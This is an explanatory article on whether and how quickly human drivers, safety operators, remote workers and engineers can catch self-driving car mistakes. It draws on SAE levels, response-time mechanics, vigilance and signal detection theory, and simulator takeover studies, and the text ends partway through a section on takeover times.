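# Human understanding of self-driving car mistakes and the time people have to respond

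## Who is expected to catch a self-driving car's mistake

A self-driving car is a car in which hardware and software do part or all of the driving. The term covers everything from family cars whose driver must always watch the road to taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. All of these systems make mistakes, and safety then often depends on a person who must notice the mistake, understand enough of what is happening, and act in time.

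In October 2025 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's software for steering, braking and accelerating under a driver's supervision. Drivers had complained that cars ran red lights and moved into oncoming lanes. Some cars appear to have stopped at a red light and then set off before it changed. Tesla says FSD needs a fully attentive driver, so the driver is expected to catch such mistakes. In the notice that opened the inquiry, *ODI Resume* (2025), NHTSA said it would examine whether drivers had any warning or "adequate time" to respond. The same question applies to anyone else a self-driving car relies on.

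### What Levels 2, 3 and 4 ask of a person

The scale in general use comes from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that could drive itself anywhere a person could). The levels describe how the work is divided between person and machine, not how well the car drives. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most here because the person still does much of the driving by hand at Levels 0 and 1, and no company yet runs a Level 5 car.

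At Level 2, partial automation, the system steers and controls speed, and the driver does the rest, which is mostly watching for objects and events and making sure the car responds to them. The driver also supervises the system, which in SAE's usage includes correcting its inappropriate actions. Drivers have to be able to take over immediately, and the definition does not require the system to give them advance notice.

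At Level 3, conditional automation, the system does all the driving within its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for, such as slow motorway traffic in fair weather. The person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but must stay receptive. The standard compares this to noticing a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without having monitored it. After the car issues a takeover request, a signal asking the person to resume control, it keeps driving for "at least several seconds". The person should also respond, unprompted, to an obvious mechanical failure such as a burst tyre.

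At Level 4, the level of driverless taxis, the system also handles its own failures. If it cannot continue, it brings the car to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition, for instance on the hard shoulder. Everyone in the car is a passenger and is not expected to do anything.

An SAE level describes the role the design gives a person, not how well the person performs it. Someone who reads messages at Level 2 is still the driver in SAE's terms. From Level 3 upwards, the system monitors its own performance, and it can request a takeover only if it has detected a problem. Silent failures are mistakes that come with no warning or request. Someone may happen to catch one, but at Level 3 and Level 4 the standard doesn't require anyone to, except for evident breakdowns like the burst tyre.

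### The people and their controls

Six kinds of people may have to deal with a mistake, and four of them have roles in the SAE standard. The other two are the engineer who repairs the system afterwards and the safety operator, an employee who sits in the vehicle during testing or early service to intervene if the system makes a mistake.

| Person | What they can see | Controls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
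| Supervising driver (Level 2) | The road, the mirrors and the car's display | Steering wheel and pedals | Seconds or less, with no assured warning |
| Level 3 user | Anything they like until a takeover request, then the road | Steering wheel and pedals | Several seconds after a request; nothing assured in a silent failure |
| Safety operator | The road and the car's displays | Usually steering wheel and pedals | Seconds or less |
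| Remote worker | Pictures and data that the car sends | Advice to the car (remote assistance), or steering, brakes and accelerator (remote driving) | Seconds to minutes |
| Passenger | The road from their seat, and any cabin screen | A request to stop | Seconds |
| Engineer | Recorded data, complaints and crash reports | Changes to the software, and limits on where cars run | Days to months |

The supervising driver is the best placed of the six, with a direct view of the scene and every control in reach, but cannot directly see what the car will do next. Some people who complained to NHTSA said that FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do. Version 15 of the software, which Tesla began sending to North American cars on 21 November 2026, adds a live picture of the surroundings with the car's planned movement drawn in, according to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). That could help, but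 drivers have to look away from the road to see it.

"Several seconds" may not be enough time for a Level 3 user to take over. *Considering human/machine interactions*, safety guidance by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf that draws on research up to about 2019, puts the buffer for a comfortable takeover at 8 to 10 seconds. A system could meet SAE's definition and still give the user less time.

Safety operators supervise the car as a Level 2 driver does, but as a paid job. Bloomfield and colleagues give two reasons why they may get worse at it as the car gets better. First, an operator who hardly ever needs to intervene loses vigilance and comes to treat signs of danger as probable false alarms. Second, engineers correct the errors that operators catch and report, so the remaining errors are increasingly the ones that operators find hard to catch.

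A remote worker depends on what the car transmits, and a remote assistant also depends on the car to ask for help. In one of SAE's examples, a driverless car stops for an object that seems too big to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The assistant never operates the brakes and has little need to hurry, because the car is already stopped. A remote driver, by contrast, steers and brakes in real time. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reported that Tesla's staff currently move stuck cars remotely. Neither arrangement offers much protection against a mistake that the car makes at speed with high confidence.

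Passengers may notice a self-driving car's mistake, but they can't always take over. Under the SAE scheme, they can ask a Level 4 car to stop, but the system may delay handing over control. Some cars, such as Tesla's two-seat Cybercab robotaxi, have no steering wheel or pedals.

Engineers are the last to have a chance to catch a mistake and have the most information, but similar mistakes can still happen months apart. In *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, Kelety (2026) reported that three driverless cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove into a freeway construction zone on 5 November 2026, and that California's motor vehicle department had recorded similar incidents on 18 May. The dates don't show whether Waymo's engineers had failed to find the cause by November or had fixed one cause and then encountered another.

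### Kinds of mistake

SAE International divides driving into subtasks, including detecting objects, classifying them, preparing a response and planning manoeuvres. Mistakes fall into roughly the same categories, plus one for errors in the system's assessment of itself.

- Failure to detect: in fog, dust or sun glare, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it, in crashes that NHTSA describes in a passage quoted by Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.
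- Misclassification: a car takes an empty bag for a solid obstacle.
- Wrong prediction of others: a car keeps its speed past a parked vehicle, which then pulls out.
- Wrong plan: a car drives straight on from a lane marked for turning only.
- Failure to recognise the system's own limits: glare blinds the cameras, and the alert comes immediately before the crash or never.

A wrong plan is the type of mistake most likely to be visible before the car moves wrongly. The indicator may come on, or the display may draw a path into the wrong lane. A misclassification can also be visible if the car displays how it classifies objects. For example, a driver who compares the screen with the road can be warned by a red light that appears green on the screen. Some of the complaints to NHTSA alleged that the car failed to display the signal correctly.

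If the car fails to detect a lorry, the display shows at most a gap where the lorry should be, which is probably harder to spot than a wrong symbol. Without a display, the first sign is that the car does not brake when a careful driver would have started to, because until then it behaves exactly as it would if it had detected the lorry. Wrong predictions are similarly hard to spot, since a display of the car's planned path does not show what the car predicts a parked vehicle will do.

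If a system does not detect that it has reached its limits, it will not alert the supervising driver, so the driver cannot rely on an alert. But the driver may be able to see the cause, such as low sun or thick fog, through the windscreen and take over before anything goes wrong.

These categories describe what happens inside the system, and observers often cannot tell them apart. The Waymo cars in the construction zone may have missed the cones, misread them or planned a bad route around them, but a bystander would have seen the same thing in each case.

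### Grasping that, what and why

Someone faced with a mistake may notice that something is wrong, predict what the car will do next, or understand why it is doing it. At the red light, the driver notices that something is wrong when the car starts to roll before the light has changed. Predicting what comes next means realising that the car will continue into the junction rather than creep forward a metre and stop. To understand why, the driver would need to know, for example, whether the software read a signal meant for another lane or read the right signal and planned badly, which nobody can tell from the driver's seat.

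To respond immediately, a person needs to know that the car is making a mistake and, usually, roughly what it will do next. Knowing what the car will do next helps a driver decide whether to intervene at all, since it may be about to brake by itself, and whether to brake or steer. The driver can work out why the mistake happened later. Trying to do so in the moment uses up the time budget, which is the interval between the first sign of a problem and the last moment at which a response can still prevent harm. Similarly, the remote assistant looking at the empty bag needs to recognise that it is a bag, but doesn't need to know how the software classified it as solid.

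For engineers repairing a self-driving car, finding the cause of a mistake matters more than noticing it. They generally know that the car went wrong, because somebody complained or crashed, and recordings can show what it did. But to decide what to change, they need the actual cause, because a merely plausible one may lead them to fix the wrong part. After a Tesla running FSD killed a pedestrian in low visibility, the company updated the software that detects degraded camera views. According to Jalopnik, further analysis found that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes under review.

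Understanding why a car makes mistakes and responding to them are not entirely separate, because drivers who learn the reasons in advance can respond faster. A driver who knows that glare blinds cameras, for example, can expect trouble at sunset. But Bloomfield and colleagues warn that people generalise from a few interactions and may credit the system with abilities it lacks.

### Where each arrangement is in service in late 2026

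Most of the people now expected to catch mistakes in real time are ordinary drivers using Level 2 systems. Tesla's chief executive Elon Musk told shareholders on 3 December 2026 that FSD had more than 1.7 million paying customers, up from about 400,000 in 2021, according to DonanımHaber's *Tesla’dan FSD için heyecanlandıran açıklama*. Twelve European countries have approved the system nationally, and European Union member states are due to vote on it on 15 December. On 4 December, Tesla announced that it would extend assisted driving in China from highways to city streets, still under the driver's supervision. The Standard's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* adds that BYD and brands backed by Huawei already have city systems.

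Level 3 remains rare, and in Europe it is declining. A United Nations regulation now allows it at up to 130 km/h, but each country must first write the rule into national law, and few have. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes Level 3 being used mainly on German roads and BMW dropping its system from the revised 7 Series. Mercedes-Benz has left its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, out of the renewed S-Class and EQS. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that the company's technology chief conceded the system had come too early. According to Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, the American version worked only in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph, on certain highways in California and Nevada.

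China is slowly moving the other way. Its industry ministry approved the country's first two Level 3 models in December 2025: a Changan saloon that may do 50 km/h on designated expressways in Chongqing, and an Arcfox that may do 80 km/h on three routes in Beijing, according to UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system*. Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* reports that a second batch of approvals is under way. BYD now has a permit to test Level 3 at up to 120 km/h, but not to sell it, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026). Level 3 is the arrangement that the fewest people use, yet Bloomfield and colleagues note that studies of takeover have mostly concerned it.

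Robotaxis have grown fastest in the United States and China. Waymo operates in 15 markets and earlier in 2026 reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, according to state regulator data cited by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Tesla's robotaxi service covers eight cities in Texas and Florida, with Cybercabs running in Austin and Dallas, as 刘 (2026) reported from the shareholder meeting in *特斯拉股东大会划重点*. In one district of Beijing, rides with an empty driver's seat have become common, according to Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem*, and Chinese operators are preparing services in Britain and Denmark.

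Freeways are the current exception. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from them after the construction-zone incidents, and the company suspended freeway rides in every market. Kelety reported that Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

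## Theory: the time a person has and the time a person needs

Suppose that a self-driving car on a motorway fails to detect a lorry that has broken down in its lane. For the person supervising the car to prevent a crash, six things have to happen:

1. The error becomes visible, for instance because the car isn't slowing down.
2. The person notices it.
3. They understand enough to choose a response. Here, that means realising that the car isn't going to stop.
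4. They choose what to do, such as braking rather than steering.
5. They move a hand or foot.
6. The car responds.

The intervention succeeds only if these steps take no longer than the time available. Posture can affect how long they take, since a driver with both feet flat on the floor has further to move than one whose foot is over the brake. According to Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, the arousal of an emergency speeds up gross movements but impairs fine ones, which probably favours stamping on the brake over steering neatly around the lorry. The brakes then take a moment to engage. For a remote driver, pictures and commands also take time to travel.

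### The time available

For a stationary obstacle, the time available follows from simple mechanics. A car at speed v reaches an obstacle at distance d after d/v seconds. If it brakes at a constant rate a, it needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, and at its original speed it would cover those metres in v/(2a) seconds. The time left before braking must start is therefore:

t = d/v − v/(2a)

Say the car is travelling at 29 m/s (65 mph), the lorry is 120 m away, and the car can brake at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. Then d/v is 4.1 seconds and v/(2a) is 2.1 seconds, so the driver has about 2 seconds to react. In that time the car travels 60 m, and it needs the other 60 m to stop.

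The time available depends on the road surface and the car's speed. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the driver has only 0.5 seconds. On a dry road at 20 m/s (45 mph), the driver has 4.6 seconds. Braking late is still much better than not braking. A driver who starts half a second after the deadline hits the lorry at about 14 m/s, which is half the original speed, with a quarter of the energy.

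The formula is optimistic because it treats the brakes as reaching full force at once. It also ignores steering, which makes it pessimistic when the next lane is free, because the driver may still be able to steer around the lorry when it is too late to stop.

A steering error can leave the driver less time than a missed obstacle. A car that is 0.8 m from the centre line and drifting towards it at 0.5 m/s crosses it in 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 seconds, whatever its forward speed. Straightening the car takes up about 0.1 seconds of that if the driver steers firmly enough to produce a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s². Noticing the drift takes longer, because cars always wander a little within their lane. If nothing looks unusual until the car has moved 0.3 m, another 0.6 seconds pass, leaving the driver about 0.9 seconds.

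According to a summary of the evidence by the researcher Olson, quoted in a report by the British transport research laboratory TRL, 85 to 95% of drivers respond within about 1.5 seconds in a reasonably clear and simple situation, and the minimum is about 0.75 seconds. With those response times, most drivers would brake for the lorry with about half a second to spare, but many would react too late to the drift. These figures are for people who are driving, and someone supervising a self-driving car may well be slower.

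### Why supervising takes longer than driving

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gave the classic explanation, drawing on chemical plants and flight decks. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to do the rest and watch the machine. Operators who mostly watch lose their manual skills, especially fine control and timing. But when they have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

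They also lack an up-to-date picture of what is going on. Bainbridge observed that plant operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking manual control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over quickly can act only on minimal information.

Some of this applies less to cars. A driver can take in a road through the windscreen much faster than an operator can take in a chemical plant. Bainbridge also argued that people have an "impossible task" if they must check a computer that makes better decisions than they do. But a driver doesn't need to follow the software's calculations to see that the car is running a red light.

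Bainbridge's point about speed is harder to dismiss. She argued that a process that can fail within a few seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response. If that isn't possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. The lorry and the drifting car are both cases of failure within a few seconds.

Another reason for delay is that supervisors don't produce the car's movements themselves. *Embodied Supervision* (2024) explains that people who steer know what command they have just given, so they can predict what they should see and feel next and easily notice a mismatch. Supervisors see only the result. The paper hypothesizes that they would anticipate better if they could feel the machine's commands through a moving control in a passive hand. If so, resting a hand on a steering wheel that turns with the car may help a driver notice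 errors as well as correct them.

Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, described the problem in terms of situation awareness, which means perceiving one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen next. In the lorry example, a driver might perceive the lorry but not comprehend that it is stationary, or might comprehend this but still project that the car will brake. In an experiment published in 1995, Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice in place of a human expert. When the program failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. They thought people had most likely lost awareness because they shifted from actively processing information to passively receiving it. People who kept more control over the task lost less awareness.

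Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, but they have used the term loosely. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) defined it by whether drivers physically control the car and whether they monitor the situation. Drivers who do both are in the loop, those who only monitor are on the loop, and those who have stopped monitoring are out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. The group, which included researchers, carmakers and regulators, cautioned that there was still no concrete evidence that automation makes drivers less able to intervene. Much of the support at the time came from aviation, where pilots who had left the control loop were slower to detect changes in how an aircraft handled.

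Staying on the loop is difficult because people are bad at watching for things that seldom happen. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this in radar operators in the 1940s, and the drop in performance over time is now known as the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge took the research to mean that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. *Underload on the Road* puts most of the decline in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off. By its account, drivers get worse quickly but don't stop noticing things altogether. In practice the loss may be larger, because a bored driver is also more likely to become drowsy or do something else, as *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* points out.

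How closely a driver watches also depends on trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, distinguish misuse (relying on automation inappropriately) from disuse (rejecting automation that could help). Drivers avoid both when their trust is calibrated, meaning it matches what the system can do. According to Lee and See, trust guides people's reliance when a system is too complex to understand completely, as driving software is for nearly all its users. A driver who trusts the system enough to look at a phone will need longer to respond than one who keeps a foot over the brake.

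Calibrated trust is of limited help with rare errors. If a car makes a serious mistake once every 10,000 km, a driver whose trust matches that record will still expect the car to be right at almost every moment.

### Intervening early or waiting

Even an alert driver who sees the lorry may not know whether to act, because the car may be about to brake by itself. If the car normally brakes for a stationary obstacle at 4 m/s², it would start braking 105 m from the lorry, about half a second after the lorry comes into view at 120 m. A driver who waits until then to see whether the car brakes has about 1.6 seconds left instead of 2.1.

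The car's usual driving style therefore affects how long its supervisor has to respond. If it normally braked at 6 m/s², it would start braking only 70 m from the lorry, and a driver who waited until then would have about a third of a second left to respond. If it normally braked more gently, at 3.5 m/s², it would start as soon as the lorry came into view, and the driver would have the full 2 seconds to notice that it hadn't started braking.

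Drivers who don't wait will often override a car that was right. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, treats monitoring as a signal detection task in which the supervisor looks for cues that something is wrong and decides whether they indicate a real problem. The cues are ambiguous because a car working properly sometimes looks as if it is failing. The supervisor has to set a threshold for acting, and any threshold produces some misses and some false alarms.

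Here is an example with invented numbers. Out of 100,000 moments at which a driver might worry, the car is really about to fail in 100. The driver is equally good at telling failures from normal driving in every row of the table, and only the threshold changes. (In the theory's terms, d′ is 2.9, which means that the average strength of the evidence differs by 2.9 standard deviations between failures and normal driving.)

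| When the driver intervenes | Failures caught | Failures missed | Unneeded interventions | Share of interventions that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the first doubt | 95 | 5 | 9,990 | 1 in 106 |
| When fairly sure | 73 | 27 | 999 | 1 in 15 |
| When almost certain | 43 | 57 | 100 | 1 in 3 |

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. To make fewer of both, the driver needs better evidence. Waiting usually provides it, but leaves less time to respond.

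Since a crash is far worse than an unnecessary touch of the brakes, it may seem obvious that drivers should act at the first doubt. Signal detection theory gives a rule for this. Let p be the share of worrying moments that are real failures. The driver should intervene if what they see is more likely under a failure than under normal driving by at least this factor:

(1 − p)/p × (cost of an unneeded intervention)/(cost of a missed failure)

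In the example, p is 1 in 1,000. If missing a failure is 1,000 times as bad as intervening needlessly, the factor is about 1, so the driver should act whenever the evidence is at least as likely under a failure as under normal driving. That driver would miss about 7% of failures and intervene needlessly in about 7% of cases without a failure.

Drivers can't do this calculation on the road, and the harms involved are hard to estimate. Sudden braking on a motorway can cause a rear-end crash. A driver who takes over at every doubt gets little benefit from the automation, and may stop using it or learn to ignore the doubts.

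Warning systems have the same problem. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) pointed out in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that imperfect sensors inflate the number of false alarms. Because real collisions are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber correct ones even if the sensors are good. Earlier warnings give the driver more time, but more of them turn out to be unnecessary. Jones notes in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* that frequent unnecessary alerts reduce trust in the system.

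### Why rarer errors can be harder to catch

If failures become ten times rarer and nothing else changes, the factor in the rule above rises from about 1 to about 10. The ideal driver should then require much stronger evidence before intervening, and would miss about 25% of failures instead of 7%. This driver never gets tired, bored or complacent, so the increase comes only from each worrying moment being less likely to be a real failure.

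Real people show a similar pattern. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024) reanalysed five online experiments in which drivers watched road videos lasting a third of a second and said after each one whether it showed a hazard that needed an immediate response. In most of the experiments, hazards appeared in 50% of the videos in one session and 4% in another. People missed a larger share of hazards when hazards were rare. When participants learned after each video whether they had been right, the miss rate was at least twice as high for rare hazards as for common ones, even among the most dangerous quarter of hazards.

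The effect was much smaller without feedback. When participants could correct their answers, the effect for the most dangerous hazards became too small to distinguish from chance, which suggests that some of the misses were slips of the finger. On the road, a slip such as pressing the wrong pedal could be as harmful as not seeing the hazard. The videos were also very short, and participants had no car to supervise. On the other hand, a good driving system makes serious errors at far fewer than 4% of the moments when a driver looks at the road.

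People may also respond more slowly when hazards are rarer. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports an average response time of 0.28 seconds in an experiment where every trial contained a hazard, and 1.67 seconds in one where half the trials did. The experiments differed in other ways, so not all of that gap is due to rarity.

In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley later named the general pattern the "automation conundrum": as automation becomes more reliable, its operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over. Bainbridge had similarly concluded that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they get so little practice on the job.

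A more reliable car can still be safer even if its driver misses a larger share of its failures. In the example, making failures ten times rarer would reduce them from 1,000 to 100 per million worrying moments, but missed failures would fall by only about two-thirds, from about 72 to 25. If the driver originally missed 7% of failures, the miss rate would have to rise to 70% to cancel the benefit completely. A real driver's miss rate could rise further than the ideal driver's, because of boredom and lost skill. We therefore can't assume that people will catch rare errors as well as they catch frequent ones in a test.

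### When the clock starts

Signal detection theory describes how much evidence people need but not how long they take to gather it. Traffic researchers have traditionally used fixed reaction times for that. *A farewell to brake reaction times?* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016) lists the usual figures: 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for an event the driver fully expects, 1.25 seconds for something unexpected but common, such as brake lights ahead, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise, such as something suddenly entering the car's path.

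Any single figure for reaction time will be too long for some emergencies and too short for others, because reaction time depends heavily on how urgent the situation is. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which the vehicle ahead braked. Average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the gap between the two vehicles when the braking began explained 88% of the variation between studies.

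It is also often unclear when to start the clock. A driver approaching a tollbooth can see it from far away but has no reason to brake yet, so counting from when it becomes visible would give an absurdly long reaction time. A car approaching on a side road is also in view long before it becomes clear that it won't give way. Deciding when to stop the clock can be difficult too, because drivers may increase their braking gradually, and they do so faster in more urgent situations.

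Markkula and colleagues analysed recordings of 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes. In most of the events, the brake lights of the vehicle ahead were already on when the driver last looked up, so they couldn't have started the reaction. The timing of braking fitted better with looming, the rate at which the vehicle ahead expands in the driver's view.

The researchers accepted that selection could have some effect, because drivers who reacted early would have avoided a near-crash and never entered the data. But the same pattern also predicted average reaction times fairly well in simulator studies, where this selection doesn't happen.

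Engström and colleagues at Waymo proposed measuring response time from the moment the driver's expectations are violated. In their model, a driver begins with a belief, such as that the vehicle ahead will keep moving. Observations that fit the belief require no response. Surprising ones add up until they reach a threshold, and then the driver brakes or swerves. The driver overreacts if the threshold is too low and acts too late if it is too high.

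One way to measure the surprise s of an observation is −log P, where P is the probability that the driver's prior belief gave to it. The accumulated evidence A then changes over time as follows:

dA/dt = k·s(t) + λ·A(t) + noise

Here k sets how strongly surprise counts, and λ is a leakage term. People respond quickly when the vehicle ahead brakes hard, because surprise builds quickly, and more slowly when a situation develops gradually. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) notes that researchers can use this to define when a response begins in ordinary traffic, where there is often no clear signal.

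The team also fitted a simpler version to 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes involving drivers who were watching the road. Annotators marked the first surprising evidence and the moment at which looming reached 0.05 radians per second, when it should be clear that the gap is closing. The time between the two is the ramp-up time, and the best fit was:

response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

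The correlation between ramp-up time and response time was 0.55, so individual drivers varied a lot around the line. The researchers then applied the formula to four simulator studies whose average response times ranged from 1.04 to 3.16 seconds. It explained 62% of the variation between these averages, though four is a small number for testing a model. Its largest error was for the study with the slowest average, where it predicted 2.36 seconds instead of 3.16.

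Later work has added the choice of manoeuvre. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) combines looming and evidence accumulation in a model of both what drivers do and when they do it, and tests that model in three scenarios.

These are mostly models of people driving by hand. A supervisor has expectations about the car as well as the traffic, and may be surprised only when the car fails to respond. *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses a model built for this situation, in which drivers accumulate evidence from the difference between how the car follows the vehicle ahead and how they would follow it. They take over when the total reaches a threshold, so a driver who likes long gaps may take over from a car that is working correctly.

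The formula from Engström and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much a later surprise would delay the response in the lorry example. For a lorry 2.5 m wide, looming reaches 0.05 radians per second at a distance of about 38 m. If a person driving by hand is surprised as soon as the lorry comes into view at 120 m, the ramp-up time is 2.8 seconds and the predicted response comes after 2.0 seconds, just before the 2.1-second deadline. If a supervisor is surprised only at 105 m, when the car should have started to brake, the predicted response comes 2.2 seconds after the lorry came into view, which is slightly too late.

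Differences this small are well within the model's error, and the ramp-up times are slightly longer than any in the data used to fit it. But the differences do show why the supervisor's expectations matter. The half-second wait adds only about a quarter of a second overall, because evidence builds up faster as the lorry gets closer, but that is enough to miss the deadline. A driver who doubted that the car would brake, perhaps because of low sun, could be surprised sooner and lose less time.

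## Simulator and test-track experiments on taking over

Researchers have put thousands of people in simulators and on test tracks to measure how quickly they can take over from a self-driving car. In most of these experiments the car issues a takeover request, but in some it makes a mistake without warning.

### How a takeover experiment works

*Highly automated driving* (2025) describes a typical experiment. Participants sit in a simulator, switch on the automation and read a text on a side screen while the car drives. When the car meets a situation it can't handle, it shows an alert and plays an audio prompt. They then have eight seconds to take back control by pressing a pedal, turning the steering wheel or pushing a button on it.

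Researchers vary almost every part of these experiments. The secondary task may be a film, a phone call or a game. The request to take over may be a sound, a light or a vibration in the seat, and the reason for it may be a crashed vehicle ahead or missing lane markings.

Drivers may grab the wheel before they have decided what to do, so the first touch is a poor sign of a safe takeover. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) review 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and cite two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly changed from one situation to another. They suggest that getting ready is largely a reflex. Many researchers therefore measure takeover time up to the first deliberate input, usually defined as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%.

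A driver can act deliberately and still choose the wrong action. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues (2019) tested drivers in a simulated car travelling at 110 km/h. The car issued a takeover request 12 seconds before it would have hit a slow vehicle ahead. In some trials, a group of faster cars was about 165 m behind in the left lane, and the driver had room to pull out. In others, the group was only about 50 m behind, and the driver had to brake. A driver who always swerved left immediately would have had a short takeover time in every trial, but would have pulled out in front of fast traffic in half of them.

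Researchers also measure the quality of the takeover, for example by how close the car came to the obstacle, how hard it braked or swerved, and whether the driver checked the mirrors. They don't agree on which measures to use. Liang and colleagues counted 38 in the literature, and some of them conflict. One team treated a large safety margin in front of the obstacle as a sign of a good takeover, while another pointed out that drivers often get that margin by braking abruptly.

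### Five seconds against seven

A study at BMW shows that a takeover can be fast but poor. In *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues put 32 BMW employees in a moving-base simulator. The car drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. The researchers told participants that the system was flawless and gave them a visually demanding task on a screen.

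After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved aside and revealed an accident in the lane. At the same moment the car sounded a tone and showed an icon. Half the participants had 5 seconds before they would reach the accident and the other half had 7. They could stop or change to the middle lane, which was free. For comparison, another group drove the same route by hand, with no warning tone.

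| Average | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First braking after the request | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering after the request | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration, after automation | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration, driving by hand | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

People who had two extra seconds took longer to start. They used part of that time to decide and the rest to carry out the manoeuvre. In the 5-second group, three people stopped when they didn't need to or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so some could have hit a car in the blind spot if there had been one.

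The peak accelerations show that the manoeuvres were violent. The 5-second group's peak was close to the hard braking assumed in the theory section's lorry example. People who had been driving by hand reached less than half that, but they had a head start because they were already watching the road.

The difference in acceleration between the two automated groups could have been due to chance, but both groups differed clearly from the people driving by hand. The experiment is therefore better evidence that 7 seconds is too short for a distracted driver than that 7 seconds is better than 5. The sample was also small. The researchers analysed 28 of the 32 participants, excluding four because the accident scene had caught their attention, and had usable data from only 13 people who drove by hand.

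Seven seconds has nevertheless become a common time budget in later experiments. Liang and colleagues give eleven examples of studies that recommended a budget, ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. In eight of them, the recommended time was at least as long as the longest time tested. These eight studies show that shorter times were worse, but they can't show that the longest time tested was enough.

More time isn't always better, because drivers may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm if they can't see a reason for it. Preferences also differ, and in one study that Liang and colleagues reviewed, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers improve as the time budget grows beyond what the driver needs, but get worse again when it becomes unnecessarily long. They cite earlier reviews, including Weaver and DeLucia's 2022 meta-analysis,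 that also found that the time budget affects how well people take over.

Liang and colleagues want cars to adjust the time budget to each driver by predicting how long that person will need and adding a buffer. In their examples, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average and the recommended budgets left another 6 seconds. But they calculated the buffer from those same recommendations, so it may be too short for the same reason. The car would also have to predict the takeover time before it issued the request. Sensors that track the driver's hands and eyes may help, but methods for judging what the driver is thinking about are still at an early stage.

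### Averages and the slow tail

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest synthesis of takeover times, covering 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which is a better way to find causes because most other things stay the same.

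| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic on the road* | 0.49 s slower |
| Visual task with the hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| Takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 s faster |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
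| Request with sound, compared with a visual one* | 1.41 s faster |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

When drivers have a longer time budget, they take over later because they check the mirrors or adjust their seat before they touch the controls. The first row therefore doesn't show that a longer budget makes people less able to take over. The 19.79-second average came from an experiment in which the car counted down from 60 seconds.

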